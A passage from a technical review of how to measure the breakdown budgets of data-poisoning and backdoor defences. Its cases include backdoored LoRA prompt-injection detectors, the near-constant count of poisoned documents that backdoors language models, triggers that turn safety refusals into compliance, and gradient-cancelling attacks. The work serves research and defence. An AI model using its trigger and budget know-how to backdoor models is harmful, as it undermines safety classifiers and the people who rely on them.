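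Schwarzschild and colleagues also argue that the percentage of poisoned data is a misleading budget for comparing attacks, because success can depend strongly on the size of the data set even when the percentage is fixed. An attack that works with 1% of 50,000 images may be a poor test at 1% of 5,000, so it is worth rechecking at the new size.

### Partition defences on a million images

Deep Partition Aggregation is a clear example of a defence whose observed breakdown was far above its certified budget. Its certificate assumes that one bad example can flip a model's vote. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested it on 1,281,167 ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and sorted into 1,000 classes. Their backdoor trigger was a black square in the centre of the image, either 16 by 16 pixels or a single pixel. They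 added it to randomly chosen training images, relabelled those images as one target class, and measured how often the defence assigned that class to test images with the same square.

| Altered training images | 16 × 16 square, one model | 16 × 16 square, 16 models | Single pixel, one model | Single pixel, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 85.2% | 56.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
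| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

With 16 models, the certificate covers a total of at most 8 insertions and deletions, which is equivalent to 4 altered images. Wang and Feizi's smallest attack altered 32 images. Every result in the table is therefore outside the guarantee and can neither confirm nor refute it.

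The observed robustness depends heavily on the trigger. If we count a 50% attack success rate as breakdown, the defence with 16 models breaks at 64 altered images with the large square, but doesn't break in the range tested with the single pixel. Reporting only the single-pixel result would suggest a breakdown budget at least 60 times higher.

The single-pixel results up to 384 images also don't show whether the defence works, because the attack fails on the undefended model too. One test image in a thousand belongs to the target class anyway, so a rate of 0.1% or 0.2% is roughly what we would expect without a backdoor. The comparison becomes informative at 1,281 images, where the attack succeeds 67.4% of the time against the undefended model and 0.4% of the time against the ensemble.

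Wang and Feizi attribute this difference to what they call poisoning overfitting. Splitting the data leaves each of the 16 models with roughly the same share of poison but only a sixteenth of the poisoned images. A network can memorise a few odd images without learning that the trigger predicts the target class. If the attack's success depended only on the share of poison, splitting the data would bring no benefit beyond the certificate.

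This benefit may not hold against an adaptive attack. Wang and Feizi argue that an obvious, mislabelled square is a strong test for partition defences, since these don't use outlier detection. But the square isn't designed to exploit the partition. They suggest that researchers might develop attacks that avoid poisoning overfitting, and such an attack could bring the observed breakdown closer to the certificate. The defence also reduced accuracy on clean images from 52.5% to 18.3% on this task.

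### Why a stronger trigger can be a weaker attack

Wang and Feizi's larger square was the stronger attack, but they enlarged it in both the training and test images, so their result may not justify testing a defence with the most conspicuous trigger available. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can choose any trigger strength for the training data but whose trigger has a fixed strength at test time, such as a sticker of limited size on a road sign.

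They analyse linear models trained on two classes that form Gaussian clouds. The attacker takes a fraction φ of the training set, all from one class, adds a trigger of strength α in a fixed direction, and changes the labels. What matters at test time is how much weight the trained model puts on the trigger's direction. For the squared loss, with a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, this weight is approximately

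$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

where A, B and C are positive and don't depend on α. For a weak trigger, the weight grows in proportion to α. For a strong one, the α² in the denominator takes over and the weight falls. The peak is at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$. At twice that strength, the weight is 80% of its maximum. At ten times, it is about 20%, the same as for a trigger ten times too weak.

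If the trigger in the training data is very strong, the model needs to put only a small weight on it to fit the poisoned examples. With such a small weight, the weaker trigger used at test time barely changes the model's output. Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight also peaks and then shrinks as the training trigger gets stronger for other common losses, including the logistic loss. A stronger training trigger also makes the model more accurate on clean data, because the poisoned examples interfere less with what it learns about the classes.

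Experiments tested the theory on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned. For logistic regression, attack success rose, peaked and declined with increasing attack strength, as the theory predicts. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern in averages over 25 runs. Because the proofs don't cover deep networks, an experimenter testing one has to find the peak by trying several strengths.

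The best trigger strength also depends on the poisoning budget. In the formula for the squared loss, C grows almost in proportion to φ, so raising the poisoned share of the training set from 1% to 4% roughly halves the best strength. If the experimenter tunes the trigger at 1% and reuses it at 4%, the model puts about 20% less weight on the trigger than it would at the best strength.

A trigger's effect depends on its direction as well as its strength. For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which the clean data vary least, where the model has little other information to counteract it. Their experiments with logistic regression and ResNet-18 are consistent with this. A patch in the corner of an image is convenient to test, but its direction may be much less damaging than the worst one the threat model allows.

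## Measuring where a defence breaks

One successful attack gives only an upper limit on the true breakdown budget. Koh and colleagues' influence attack worked on the Enron dataset with 1% poison, for example, but half as much might have been enough. An experimenter has to run an attack at many budgets to find the smallest one at which it succeeds. Training is also partly random, so an attack with the same budget can succeed in one training run and fail in another.

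A careful measurement takes six steps:

1. Choose the failure criterion before running any attack, including how often it must occur. An example is "attack success above 50% in at least half of all training runs".
2. Train models on unpoisoned data in the same way, apply the same defence, and record how often they meet the criterion anyway.
3. Run the attack on a coarse grid of budgets, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 examples, retuning it at each one.
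4. Repeat every budget with several random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples.
5. Add more budgets around the point where survival turns into failure.
6. Report an interval, along with the number of runs behind it.

Suppose an attack never succeeds with 100 poisoned documents, always succeeds with 250, and nobody has tried a number in between. The empirical breakdown point is 250, but this attack may need as few as 101, and a better one might need fewer. Some experiments can't test finer steps. With twenty workers, for example, the fraction an attacker controls can only change in steps of 5%.

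### Fixing the criterion before seeing the data

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes attacks on a system that looks up building regulations before answering questions. The attacker plants documents in the system's library instead of altering its training data, but the measurement problem is the same. The hypotheses and their thresholds were registered before the first attack. One threshold was success on more than 10% of 150 questions, and with five planted passages per question the attack succeeded on 33, or 22%. Another prediction was that an attack on the system's knowledge graph, a network of facts extracted from the documents, would work better. It succeeded on only 22 questions, and readers can see that the prediction failed because it was on record.

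The same thesis shows how a reasonable criterion can mislead. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer left out the correct value, contained the attacker's value and was not a refusal. The full defence met its registered target by this measure, but every configuration that checked answers against their sources did so by refusing 69–80% of the poisoned queries, and the checks lowered accuracy on clean data by up to 74 points. If failure had meant not giving the right answer, these configurations would have failed on most of the questions. A criterion for breakdown therefore needs a minimum for usefulness as well as a maximum for attack success.

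### Three thresholds for one attack

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measures a breakdown in unusual detail. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra parameters that fits a large language model to a particular task while the original parameters stay fixed. Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, texts that try to make a language model ignore its instructions. The clean training set had 546 examples, to which Lelle added injections that contained a trigger phrase and were labelled "benign". Attack success is the share of 60 test injections that the adapter classifies as benign when they contain the trigger.

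Lelle began with one seed and a coarse grid. With up to 10 poisoned examples, attack success never exceeded 1.7%, and with 25 or 50 it was 100%. A second set of runs covered every number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, with three seeds each, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
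| 16 | 30.6% | 6.8 |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 |

The coarse grid had suggested a sudden jump, but the finer one shows a gradual rise. Lelle reads three thresholds from the finer grid: 15 examples (equal to 2.7% of the clean data) for a detectable effect, 19 (3.5%) for about 50% success, and 23 (4.2%) for more than 90%. Someone who chose the criterion after seeing these results could match a prediction of either 15 or 23.

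The threshold of 15 is the least certain because the fine grid starts there. Lelle trained one adapter with 10 poisoned examples and none with 11 to 14, so a detectable effect may begin with fewer than 15.

The unpoisoned control also needs to be tested on inputs that contain the trigger. One clean adapter missed 5 of the 60 injections without the trigger but only 1 of 60 with it, so the baseline for attack success is 1 in 60. Testing the adapter only without the trigger would have given a baseline five times as high.

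Lelle then repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, using budgets of 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 with three seeds each. This larger model broke at a smaller budget than the first.

| Criterion | Examples needed, 1.5 billion parameters | Examples needed, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success above 50% | 19 | 6 or 7 |
| Mean attack success above 90% | 23 | 11 to 15 |

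The results for the larger model are ranges because its grid has gaps. Results also vary between seeds. With five poisoned examples, the three adapters reached 3%, 15% and 58%, so using only the seed that reached 58% would have put the 50% threshold at five examples or fewer.

These numbers do not carry over to other set-ups. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, a model from a different family, 25 poisoned examples gave an average success of 71% across three seeds, and one seed stayed at about 30%. When Lelle halved the adapter's rank, which controls how many parameters it has, success with the same 25 examples on the original model fell from 100% to 53%.

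### Fitting a dose-response curve

Reading a threshold from individual budgets makes it depend on a few noisy runs. A dose-response curve uses all of them at once. A common choice is the logistic curve

$$p(b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b - b_{50})/s}},$$

where b is the budget, p(b) is the attack success, $b_{50}$ is the budget that gives 50% success and s controls how gradual the rise is. We can fit it to Lelle's ten averages by drawing a straight line through their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The result is a $b_{50}$ of about 18 examples and 90% success at about 23.

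The curve also puts 5% success at 10 or 11 examples, which supports the suspicion that the effect begins before 15. But no run in the fit used fewer than 15 examples, so this estimate depends on the logistic shape holding below that point and is much less reliable than an estimate between tested budgets.

The curve can only rise, but Lelle's average falls from 78.9% at 21 examples to 68.9% at 22. With three seeds at each budget, the standard error of that difference is about 15 points, so chance could easily explain the 10-point fall, and more runs would show whether it does.

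If the dip had persisted over another fifty runs, it would have meant that this attack uses the extra poison badly. The worst possible damage can't fall as the budget grows, because an attacker who may add 22 examples can always stop at 21. Fitting a rising curve would have hidden the problem, and the single threshold read from that curve would have been meaningless. The experimenter should instead have reported the results at every budget and improved the attack.

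### How much a handful of runs can show

If a defence survives 20 independent training runs under attack, how often might it still fail? Let p be the probability of failure in one run. The chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs is $(1 - p)^{20}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139.$$

So the failure rate could be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. With three runs, the usual number in this literature, the limit is 63%, so a defence that survived all three could still fail more than half the time.

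Searching a grid creates the opposite risk, which is reporting a breakdown that the poison didn't cause. Suppose an unpoisoned model meets the failure criterion in 5% of runs, perhaps because the criterion is a single wrong prediction. Testing ten poisoning budgets with three seeds each takes 30 runs, and the chance of at least one failure is 79% even if the poison has no effect. The experimenter should therefore compare failure rates with those of the unpoisoned model and rerun the lowest failing budget with new seeds.

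Counting test examples as if they were training runs is a common way to overstate the evidence. At 22 poisoned examples, Lelle's three adapters classified 60 injections each, or 180 in total. All 60 answers from one adapter share the same training run, so the 180 answers are not independent trials. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about 62% to 76% around 68.9%. Using the three adapters' averages instead, and assuming they follow a normal distribution, gives an interval of about 15% to 100%. Predicting how vulnerable a new adapter would be requires testing more adapters, because more test injections would only improve the estimates for these three.

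In Lelle's experiments, the seed controls which injections the attacker poisons, the adapter's starting parameters and the order of training. Lelle attributes the wide spread between 18 and 22 examples to the choice of injections. That may be right, but the design can't separate the effect of that choice from the effects of the other two. Separating them would require fixing the poisoned examples while varying the starting parameters and training order, then doing the reverse.

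All of Lelle's adapters were trained on one collection of prompts, so running more seeds, even a thousand, would make the threshold more precise for that collection only. A claim about prompt-injection classifiers in general would need results from several collections and an interval that includes the variation between them.

### A never-poisoned twin

Published evaluations of backdoor defences usually report how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean inputs. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue that this number is hard to interpret without a control. They train a twin of each poisoned model with the same recipe, schedule and seed but almost no poison, then apply the same defence to both. The benchmark software, BackdoorBench, doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins contain ten poisoned images out of 50,000. Xu and colleagues accept a twin only if the attack succeeds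 less than 5% of the time.

TARE measures how much accuracy a defence loses, not its breakdown budget, but its control reveals a problem that affects both measurements. For three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks, the settings schedule the first cut to the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for epoch 100. Training ends at that epoch, so the cut never happens and the models remain undertrained. Defences that involve further training then make up for the missing training and appear to improve accuracy. On twins for one of these attacks, WaNet, three such defences raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. When they gave the faulty schedule to models for BadNets, which normally has a working one, a loss of 0.50 points became a gain of 2.08.

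The schedule also changed whether the defences worked. With 10% poison and the normal schedule, the three defences removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 combinations of seed and defence. With the faulty schedule, they removed it in only 15. If breakdown is defined as the backdoor remaining in at least half of the runs, the defences survive 10% poison with the normal schedule but break down with the faulty one. No robustness bound based only on the poisoning budget would predict this difference.

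ABL, one of the defences, again shows why attack success can't be the only criterion. It wrecked 41 of 50 twins that had essentially nothing to remove. A model that can no longer classify images can still pass a test that measures only whether the trigger works.

#### What happened to the registered predictions

Xu and colleagues wrote down many of their predictions before the relevant runs, including several about the poisoning rate.

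| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At 10% poison, correcting or breaking the schedule reverses the sign of the cost | Held |
| The same at 5% poison | Held |
| Four predictions about the same test at 1% poison | Could not be tested, and counted as failed |
| For BadNets, the reported cost rises between 5% and 20% poison | Failed: it fell for all eight defences |
| For two other attacks, Blended and LF, the cost falls as the poison increases | Failed: it fell in none of four comparisons |

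At 1% poison, most of the undefended models never acquired the backdoor, so the defences had nothing to remove. Xu and colleagues count these predictions as failed, which keeps them from dropping an inconvenient test without saying so. But unlike the BadNets runs, which contradict the prediction, the 1% runs provide no evidence about the schedule.

A plausible explanation for the BadNets result is that more poison lowers the model's initial accuracy, so there is less accuracy to lose when the defence is applied. The predictions failed for Blended and LF, so the pattern in the eight matching BadNets results doesn't hold for every attack.

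Xu and colleagues hosted all 25 registrations themselves, not in an independent registry, and report that they made six analysis decisions after some data existed, one of them after seeing the outcome. They also found that a defence's settings need to be fixed in advance. BackdoorBench chooses the pruning threshold of one defence, ANP, by looking at attack success on the test set, which no real defender could do. With a rule that doesn't use attack success, the loss from ANP on BadNets twins rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. Xu and colleagues had predicted that the two rules would agree to within one point.

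### Should the budget be a count or a fraction?

Poisoning budgets are often expressed as a fraction of the training data, on the assumption that clean data dilutes the poison. If that is right, an attacker who needs 100 documents against one model needs 2,000 against a model trained on 20 times as much data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch.

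Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and used three random seeds. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A backdoor counted as working if perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the generated text is, rose by more than 50.

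The attack never worked with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every model with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200. Any cut-off for success between a 50-point and a 200-point increase gives the same result. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

These results rule out the hypothesis that an attacker must poison a fixed fraction of the training data. If 100 poisoned documents are too few for the 600-million-parameter model, a fixed fraction would require more than 2,100 for the 13-billion-parameter model, but 250 were enough. The evidence that the required number is constant is weaker, because the experiments tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents. A threshold of 110 documents for the smallest model and 240 for the largest would produce the same final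 results. Measurements during training suggest that the threshold grows less than this with model size, because backdoors took hold after models of different sizes had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

Three successes in three runs show only that the success rate for one set-up is at least 37%, at 95% confidence. If all eight set-ups share the same rate, the 24 successes with 250 documents raise this lower bound to 88%.

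#### Separating model size from data size

In the main comparison, larger models also had more data. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could cancel out the dilution of the poison by the extra clean data. The runs with half and twice the data help separate these two effects because they vary the amount of clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. The attack was about equally effective across these runs.

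Experiments on fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, cover a wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, with poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. They varied the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and summarised the attack success with the formula

$$0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where n is the size of the data set and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, 50% success takes about 17 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000. A hundred times more data adds only three or four.

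The formula is useful as a summary but unreliable as a source of thresholds. Its predicted success rate can't exceed 86%, so it can't give a threshold for 90% success. For a second model, GPT-3.5-turbo, the published formula predicts 80% success with about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000, but the actual runs needed between 50 and 90. Rounding may explain the difference, because the formula contains the coefficient 0.9, and a value of 0.94 before rounding would give 54 examples. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation.

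The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on how the model is trained. With 1,000 examples, an attack on GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned ones to exceed 80% success at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. In another experiment, putting more poisoned examples in each training batch increased the total needed. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a result for one attack and one training recipe, and a different recipe could change it several-fold even if the amount of clean data made no difference.

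#### What this means for guarantees stated as fractions

The results don't contradict any of the certificates in the earlier sections, because these models had no certified defence. They are also compatible with impossibility thresholds, because a poor algorithm can fail far below such a threshold. Bounds on average error, such as the one from Steinhardt and colleagues, apply to ordinary test inputs, not inputs that contain a trigger.

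The results undermine the assumption that poisoning a small fraction of the training data poses little threat. An earlier study of language-model poisoning assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed. For backdoors in large models, experimenters should report the number of poisoned documents and the size of the data set, so that readers can work out the fraction.

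A defence could still offer more protection as the amount of data grows. For example, Deep Partition Aggregation's certified count grows in proportion to the data if the vote shares and the number of examples per model stay the same. The near-constant count applies to ordinary training, and nobody has shown that it must apply to every defence.

Souly and colleagues tested no models above 13 billion parameters and only simple backdoors. More complex behaviour might take more poison. They also didn't put the models through realistic safety training. In smaller tests of backdoors that switched the output from English to German, further training on counterexamples brought attack success close to zero for one model and below 30% for another. If a backdoor counts only when it survives until the model reaches its users, the breakdown budget may be well above 250 documents.

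### Testing a theory of easy backdoors

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation for why a backdoor attack can succeed with so little poison. They use the same kind of Gaussian classes and relabelled triggers as Flynn and colleagues, but their trigger has the same strength α in training and at test time. They calculate the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen attack success rate when a fraction π of one class is poisoned.

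For a linear classifier, the poison tilts the decision boundary by an amount proportional to πα. At test time the trigger pushes the input a distance α in the same direction, so the total effect is proportional to πα². Seddik and Seddik then add a neuron that squares its input along a direction aligned with the trigger, as a simple stand-in for a network that learns its own features. The poison gives this neuron a weight proportional to πα², and a triggered input produces a squared response proportional to α². The effect is now proportional to πα⁴. For small π, the required strengths are

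$$\alpha_{\text{linear}} \propto \pi^{-1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{feature learning}} \propto \pi^{-1/4}.$$

An attacker with 100 times less poison needs a trigger ten times stronger against the linear classifier, but only about three times stronger against the feature-learning model. Seddik and Seddik confirmed this scaling by training models on data sampled from Gaussian distributions, some fitted to real images.

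They present the result as a theoretical counterpart to the near-constant counts, but their law predicts something different when the trigger stays the same. If πα⁴ has to reach a fixed value and α is constant, π must be constant too, so the number of poisoned examples must grow in proportion to the data. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs with 250 poisoned documents, the poisoned fraction fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Under the theory, the trigger should have become 2.2 times stronger to compensate, but the attack was the same throughout.

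Perhaps larger models respond more strongly to the same trigger, which would have a similar effect to raising α. That can't explain the fine-tuning results, where the model stayed the same. The data set grew 100-fold in those experiments, so the theory predicts 100 times as many poisoned examples, but the fitted formula gives an increase from 17 to 20.

The mismatch may arise because the theory assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the average loss over unlimited data, which leaves out the number of examples, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate alone could change the required count more than fourfold. The smallest fraction in Seddik and Seddik's experiments, 1% of one class, is also thousands of times larger than the poisoned share of the 13-billion-parameter model's data. Their argument gives a reason why feature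 learning lets an attacker use a weaker trigger, but it doesn't explain why the count barely changes. To test it directly, an experimenter could train one network on data sets of several sizes, vary the strength of an image trigger, and measure how the required strength changes with the poisoned fraction.

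## A tested threshold for poisoning classifiers

Lu and colleagues tested their reachability threshold by attacking classifiers with amounts of poison below and above it. An experimenter can calculate the threshold for any chosen set of parameters without training a model, and can therefore make the prediction before running the attack.

### Cancelling the gradient

Adding the value 5,980 to the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 raises their mean to 1,000. The mean is the estimate θ that minimises half the sum of squared errors, and each value x contributes θ − x to the gradient of this loss. At θ = 1,000, the five clean values contribute 4,980 in total and the added value contributes 1,000 − 5,980 = −4,980. These cancel, so 1,000 minimises the loss for the six values.

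Reachability is the same condition for any model. Take target parameters w, and let $g_c$ and $g_p$ be the average gradients of the loss over the clean and poisoned data, both calculated at w. If the poison equals a fraction ε of the clean data, the target is reachable when some permitted poison gives

$$g_c + \varepsilon\, g_p = 0.$$

In logistic regression the loss is convex, so a zero gradient means training has reached the minimum loss. A neural network's loss can have many points with zero gradient, and training may settle at one other than the target.

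Least-squares regression has no positive threshold. An example with input x and value y has the gradient (w·x − y)x, and since the attacker can make y as large as they like, a single example can cancel any clean gradient. Lu and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional data set. Their attack produced the target line at every budget they tried. The poisoned points were further from the clean data when there were fewer of them.

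### The limit for logistic regression

In two-class logistic regression, let y be +1 or −1 and let t = y(w·x). This number, the margin, is positive if the target model agrees with the example's label, and it grows with the model's confidence. The example's gradient is −yx/(1 + eᵗ), so its component along w, multiplied by the length of w, is

$$-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}.$$

A harmful target usually misclassifies many clean examples with confidence. Shrinking its parameters would make those mistakes less confident and lower the clean loss, so w·$g_c$ is positive. To offset this, the poison's gradient must have a negative dot product with w, which requires examples whose labels match the target model's predictions.

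There is a limit to how much each of these examples can supply. If t is close to zero, the contribution is small because t itself is small. If t is large, the model already fits the example so well that the loss is nearly flat. The best value is t = 1.28, where the model gives the example's label a probability of 78%, and the contribution is about −0.28. The average over the poison can't be lower than that, so cancelling the clean gradient requires

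$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \frac{w\cdot g_c}{0.278} \approx 3.6\; w\cdot g_c.$$

If w·$g_c$ is negative, τ is zero, because the poison has to push in the opposite direction and examples that the target misclassifies can push that way without limit.

The argument so far covers only one direction, but for two classes and unrestricted inputs the threshold is also sufficient. The attacker can use copies of a single example that lies along the direction of $g_c$. The example's gradient points opposite to $g_c$, so the attacker can cancel every component of $g_c$ by choosing the right distance and number of copies.

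Lu and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The clean data are three points on a line, with 1 and −1 labelled positive and 0 labelled negative. The best logistic model ignores position and gives "positive" a probability of 2/3. Suppose the attacker wants a model that gives "positive" a probability of 4/5. The formula gives τ ≈ 0.66, or 1.99 examples, so one poisoned example is too few. Adding two positive examples at 0 is enough, because four of the five labels are then positive.

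Both models classify every point as positive, so they have the same accuracy, but one requires no poisoned examples and the other requires two. The threshold depends on the target's confidence as well as its predictions.

### Gradient Canceling

Gradient Canceling looks for poison that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert g_c + \varepsilon\, g_p \rVert^2.$$

The target parameters mostly come from GradPC, which damages a model by overwriting its parameters directly, within a limit on how far they may move. GradPC adds no data, so it shows how much damage an attacker could do with direct access to the model. Gradient Canceling then searches for training data that would produce those parameters. It adjusts the content of randomly chosen clean examples without retraining the model during the search, which reduces the computation needed. Lu and colleagues then retrain the model from scratch on the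 clean and altered examples together and measure its accuracy.

The gradient remaining at the target shows how close the attack came to satisfying the reachability condition, and the accuracy shows how much harm the attack did.

### Tests with two classes

The first test used 200 points clustered around the four corners of a square, which logistic regression classifies perfectly. Lu and colleagues took a grid of targets, all with zero accuracy, and computed τ for each. The attack reduced accuracy from 100% to zero only when the budget was at least τ, and the gradient left at the target fell sharply near the same budget. This is good evidence for the theory because τ differed between targets and the attack's outcome changed with it.

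Lu and colleagues ran a finer test on the three-point example. With a poisoning budget of 0.52, the attack failed to reach the 4/5 model at any learning rate they tried. Dividing the target parameters by 1.1 lowered the threshold to about 0.51, and the attack then reached the new target straight away.

Lu and colleagues also ran two-class tests on 1,000 synthetic points with ten features and on MNIST's 1s and 7s. Once the budget passed τ, the attack did about as much damage as overwriting the parameters. The agreement was looser in higher dimensions, which they attribute mainly to the attack having more trouble converging. This is plausible because suitable poison exists above τ in this setting if the inputs are unrestricted. An experimenter could confirm that the search is the problem by showing that training on the known solution, copies of one example along $g_c$, reaches the target when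 Gradient Canceling doesn't.

### Most of the accuracy goes before the threshold

The larger tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten classes each, and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs with 200 classes. The table shows accuracy lost in percentage points and poisoning budgets as shares of the clean data.

| Model | Target parameters | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison | Poison at reported threshold | Reported threshold |
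|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 | 1.15 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 | 2.48 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 | 1.29 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 | 1.08 |

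At the reported threshold, the attack caused 92% to 98% of the damage that the target parameters would have caused. But the accuracy figures show no sudden drop there. For logistic regression, going from 10% poison to the threshold, where poison makes up 53% of the mixture, lowers accuracy by less than 6 additional percentage points.

The theorem allows this because it does not rule out the attacker reaching other parameters, many of which make the same predictions as the target. A linear classifier picks the class with the highest score, so halving all its parameters lowers its confidence without changing any prediction.

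Lu and colleagues halved the logistic regression target and ran the attack again. The target's accuracy stayed the same, but its reported threshold fell from 1.15 to 0.54. With 3% poison, the attack now lowered accuracy by 44.11 points instead of 22.97. With 100% poison, it lowered accuracy by 79.55 points, more than the 70.87-point drop the target itself would cause. Training must therefore have settled on a different, less accurate model than the target, even though the budget was well above the reported threshold. So accuracy is an unreliable sign of whether an attack has reached its target.

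As the attacker scales the target's parameters down toward zero, the threshold also approaches zero, but the predictions stay the same. For a two-class linear classifier with unrestricted inputs, an attacker with any nonzero budget can therefore reach a harmful target by scaling it down far enough. Smaller budgets require larger poisoned examples, because fewer of them have to cancel the same clean gradient. When input size is unlimited, the threshold for one target does not give a safety margin for accuracy, because an equally harmful target can have a threshold arbitrarily close to zero.

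### Which constant belongs in the formula

The 0.28 in the formula is the limit for two classes. With c classes, Lu and colleagues prove that one poisoned example can contribute as much as $W((c-1)/e)$, where W is Lambert's function, the inverse of $xe^x$. This limit is about 1.10 for ten classes and 3.15 for 200. The proved thresholds are therefore about a quarter of the reported ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about an eleventh on TinyImageNet. The proved thresholds are 0.29 for logistic regression, 0.63 for the fully connected network and about 0.10 for ResNet-34.

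Lu and colleagues report the two-class value throughout the table because they found it "much more indicative". The value proved for ten classes may well be too low. An example makes the largest possible contribution only if the target model spreads the remaining probability evenly over all the wrong classes, and the attacker may be unable to arrange this for every example. The proof also combines the gradient's components into a single number, whereas reaching the target requires every component to cancel. But no theorem shows that the true threshold for ten classes equals the two-class value.

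One result from Lu and colleagues suggests that the threshold for ten classes can be lower than the two-class formula gives. In a separate experiment, they targeted the parameters that an earlier attack, TGDA, had produced with poison equal to 100% of the clean data. They report a threshold of 2.33 for this target with logistic regression. If that figure uses the two-class formula, as their main results do, TGDA reached those parameters with less than half the poison that the formula requires. The ten-class threshold would be about 0.59, which is consistent with TGDA's success. If the target also came from a model trained to convergence on TGDA's poison, as this comparison assumes, the two-class formula is not a lower bound for ten classes.

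On the same target, Gradient Canceling with 100% poison lowered accuracy by only 5.53 points, compared with TGDA's 8.97. This matters for another test, in which Lu and colleagues fixed the poison at 100% and chose MNIST targets with increasingly high thresholds. When the reported threshold was above 1, the gradient left at the target levelled off above zero. They took this to confirm the theory, but for ten classes the proof rules out success only when the two-class figure is above about 4. Between 1 and 4, the attack may have failed to find poison that exists.

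The close agreement at the reported threshold also partly reflects how Lu and colleagues chose the targets. They prepared several candidates for each model, kept those for which the attack's objective fell below a tenth of its starting value at a budget near τ, and then picked the one that did the most damage on validation data. This filter would have removed any candidate that the attack could not nearly reach at τ before the final comparison. It is fairly loose, though, because the objective is the squared length of the gradient, so a candidate could pass with almost a third of the original length remaining.

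The two-class experiments therefore test a theorem, while the larger ones mostly support the rule of thumb that Gradient Canceling gets close to suitable targets when the budget is around 3.6 w·$g_c$. This rule could help someone plan an attack experiment. To show that it predicts anything, an experimenter would have to fix the constant in advance, choose targets without checking whether the attack can reach them, and try several budgets between the proved and reported thresholds. For logistic regression, the table includes only one budget in that range, 100%.

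### Limits on the inputs, and Sever

The thresholds allow poisoned inputs of any size, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Lu and colleagues also ran Gradient Canceling with the poisoned images clipped to the range of the clean ones. They tested both versions against Sever, a defence that removes the training points with the most unusual gradients. These are the results for logistic regression on MNIST, again in points of accuracy lost.

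| Poison | No clipping | Clipping | No clipping, with Sever | Clipping, with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.79 | 11.28 | 12.81 | 9.66 |
| 10% | 63.83 | 26.77 | 59.79 | 25.53 |
| 100% | 67.01 | 28.99 | 65.01 | 27.89 |

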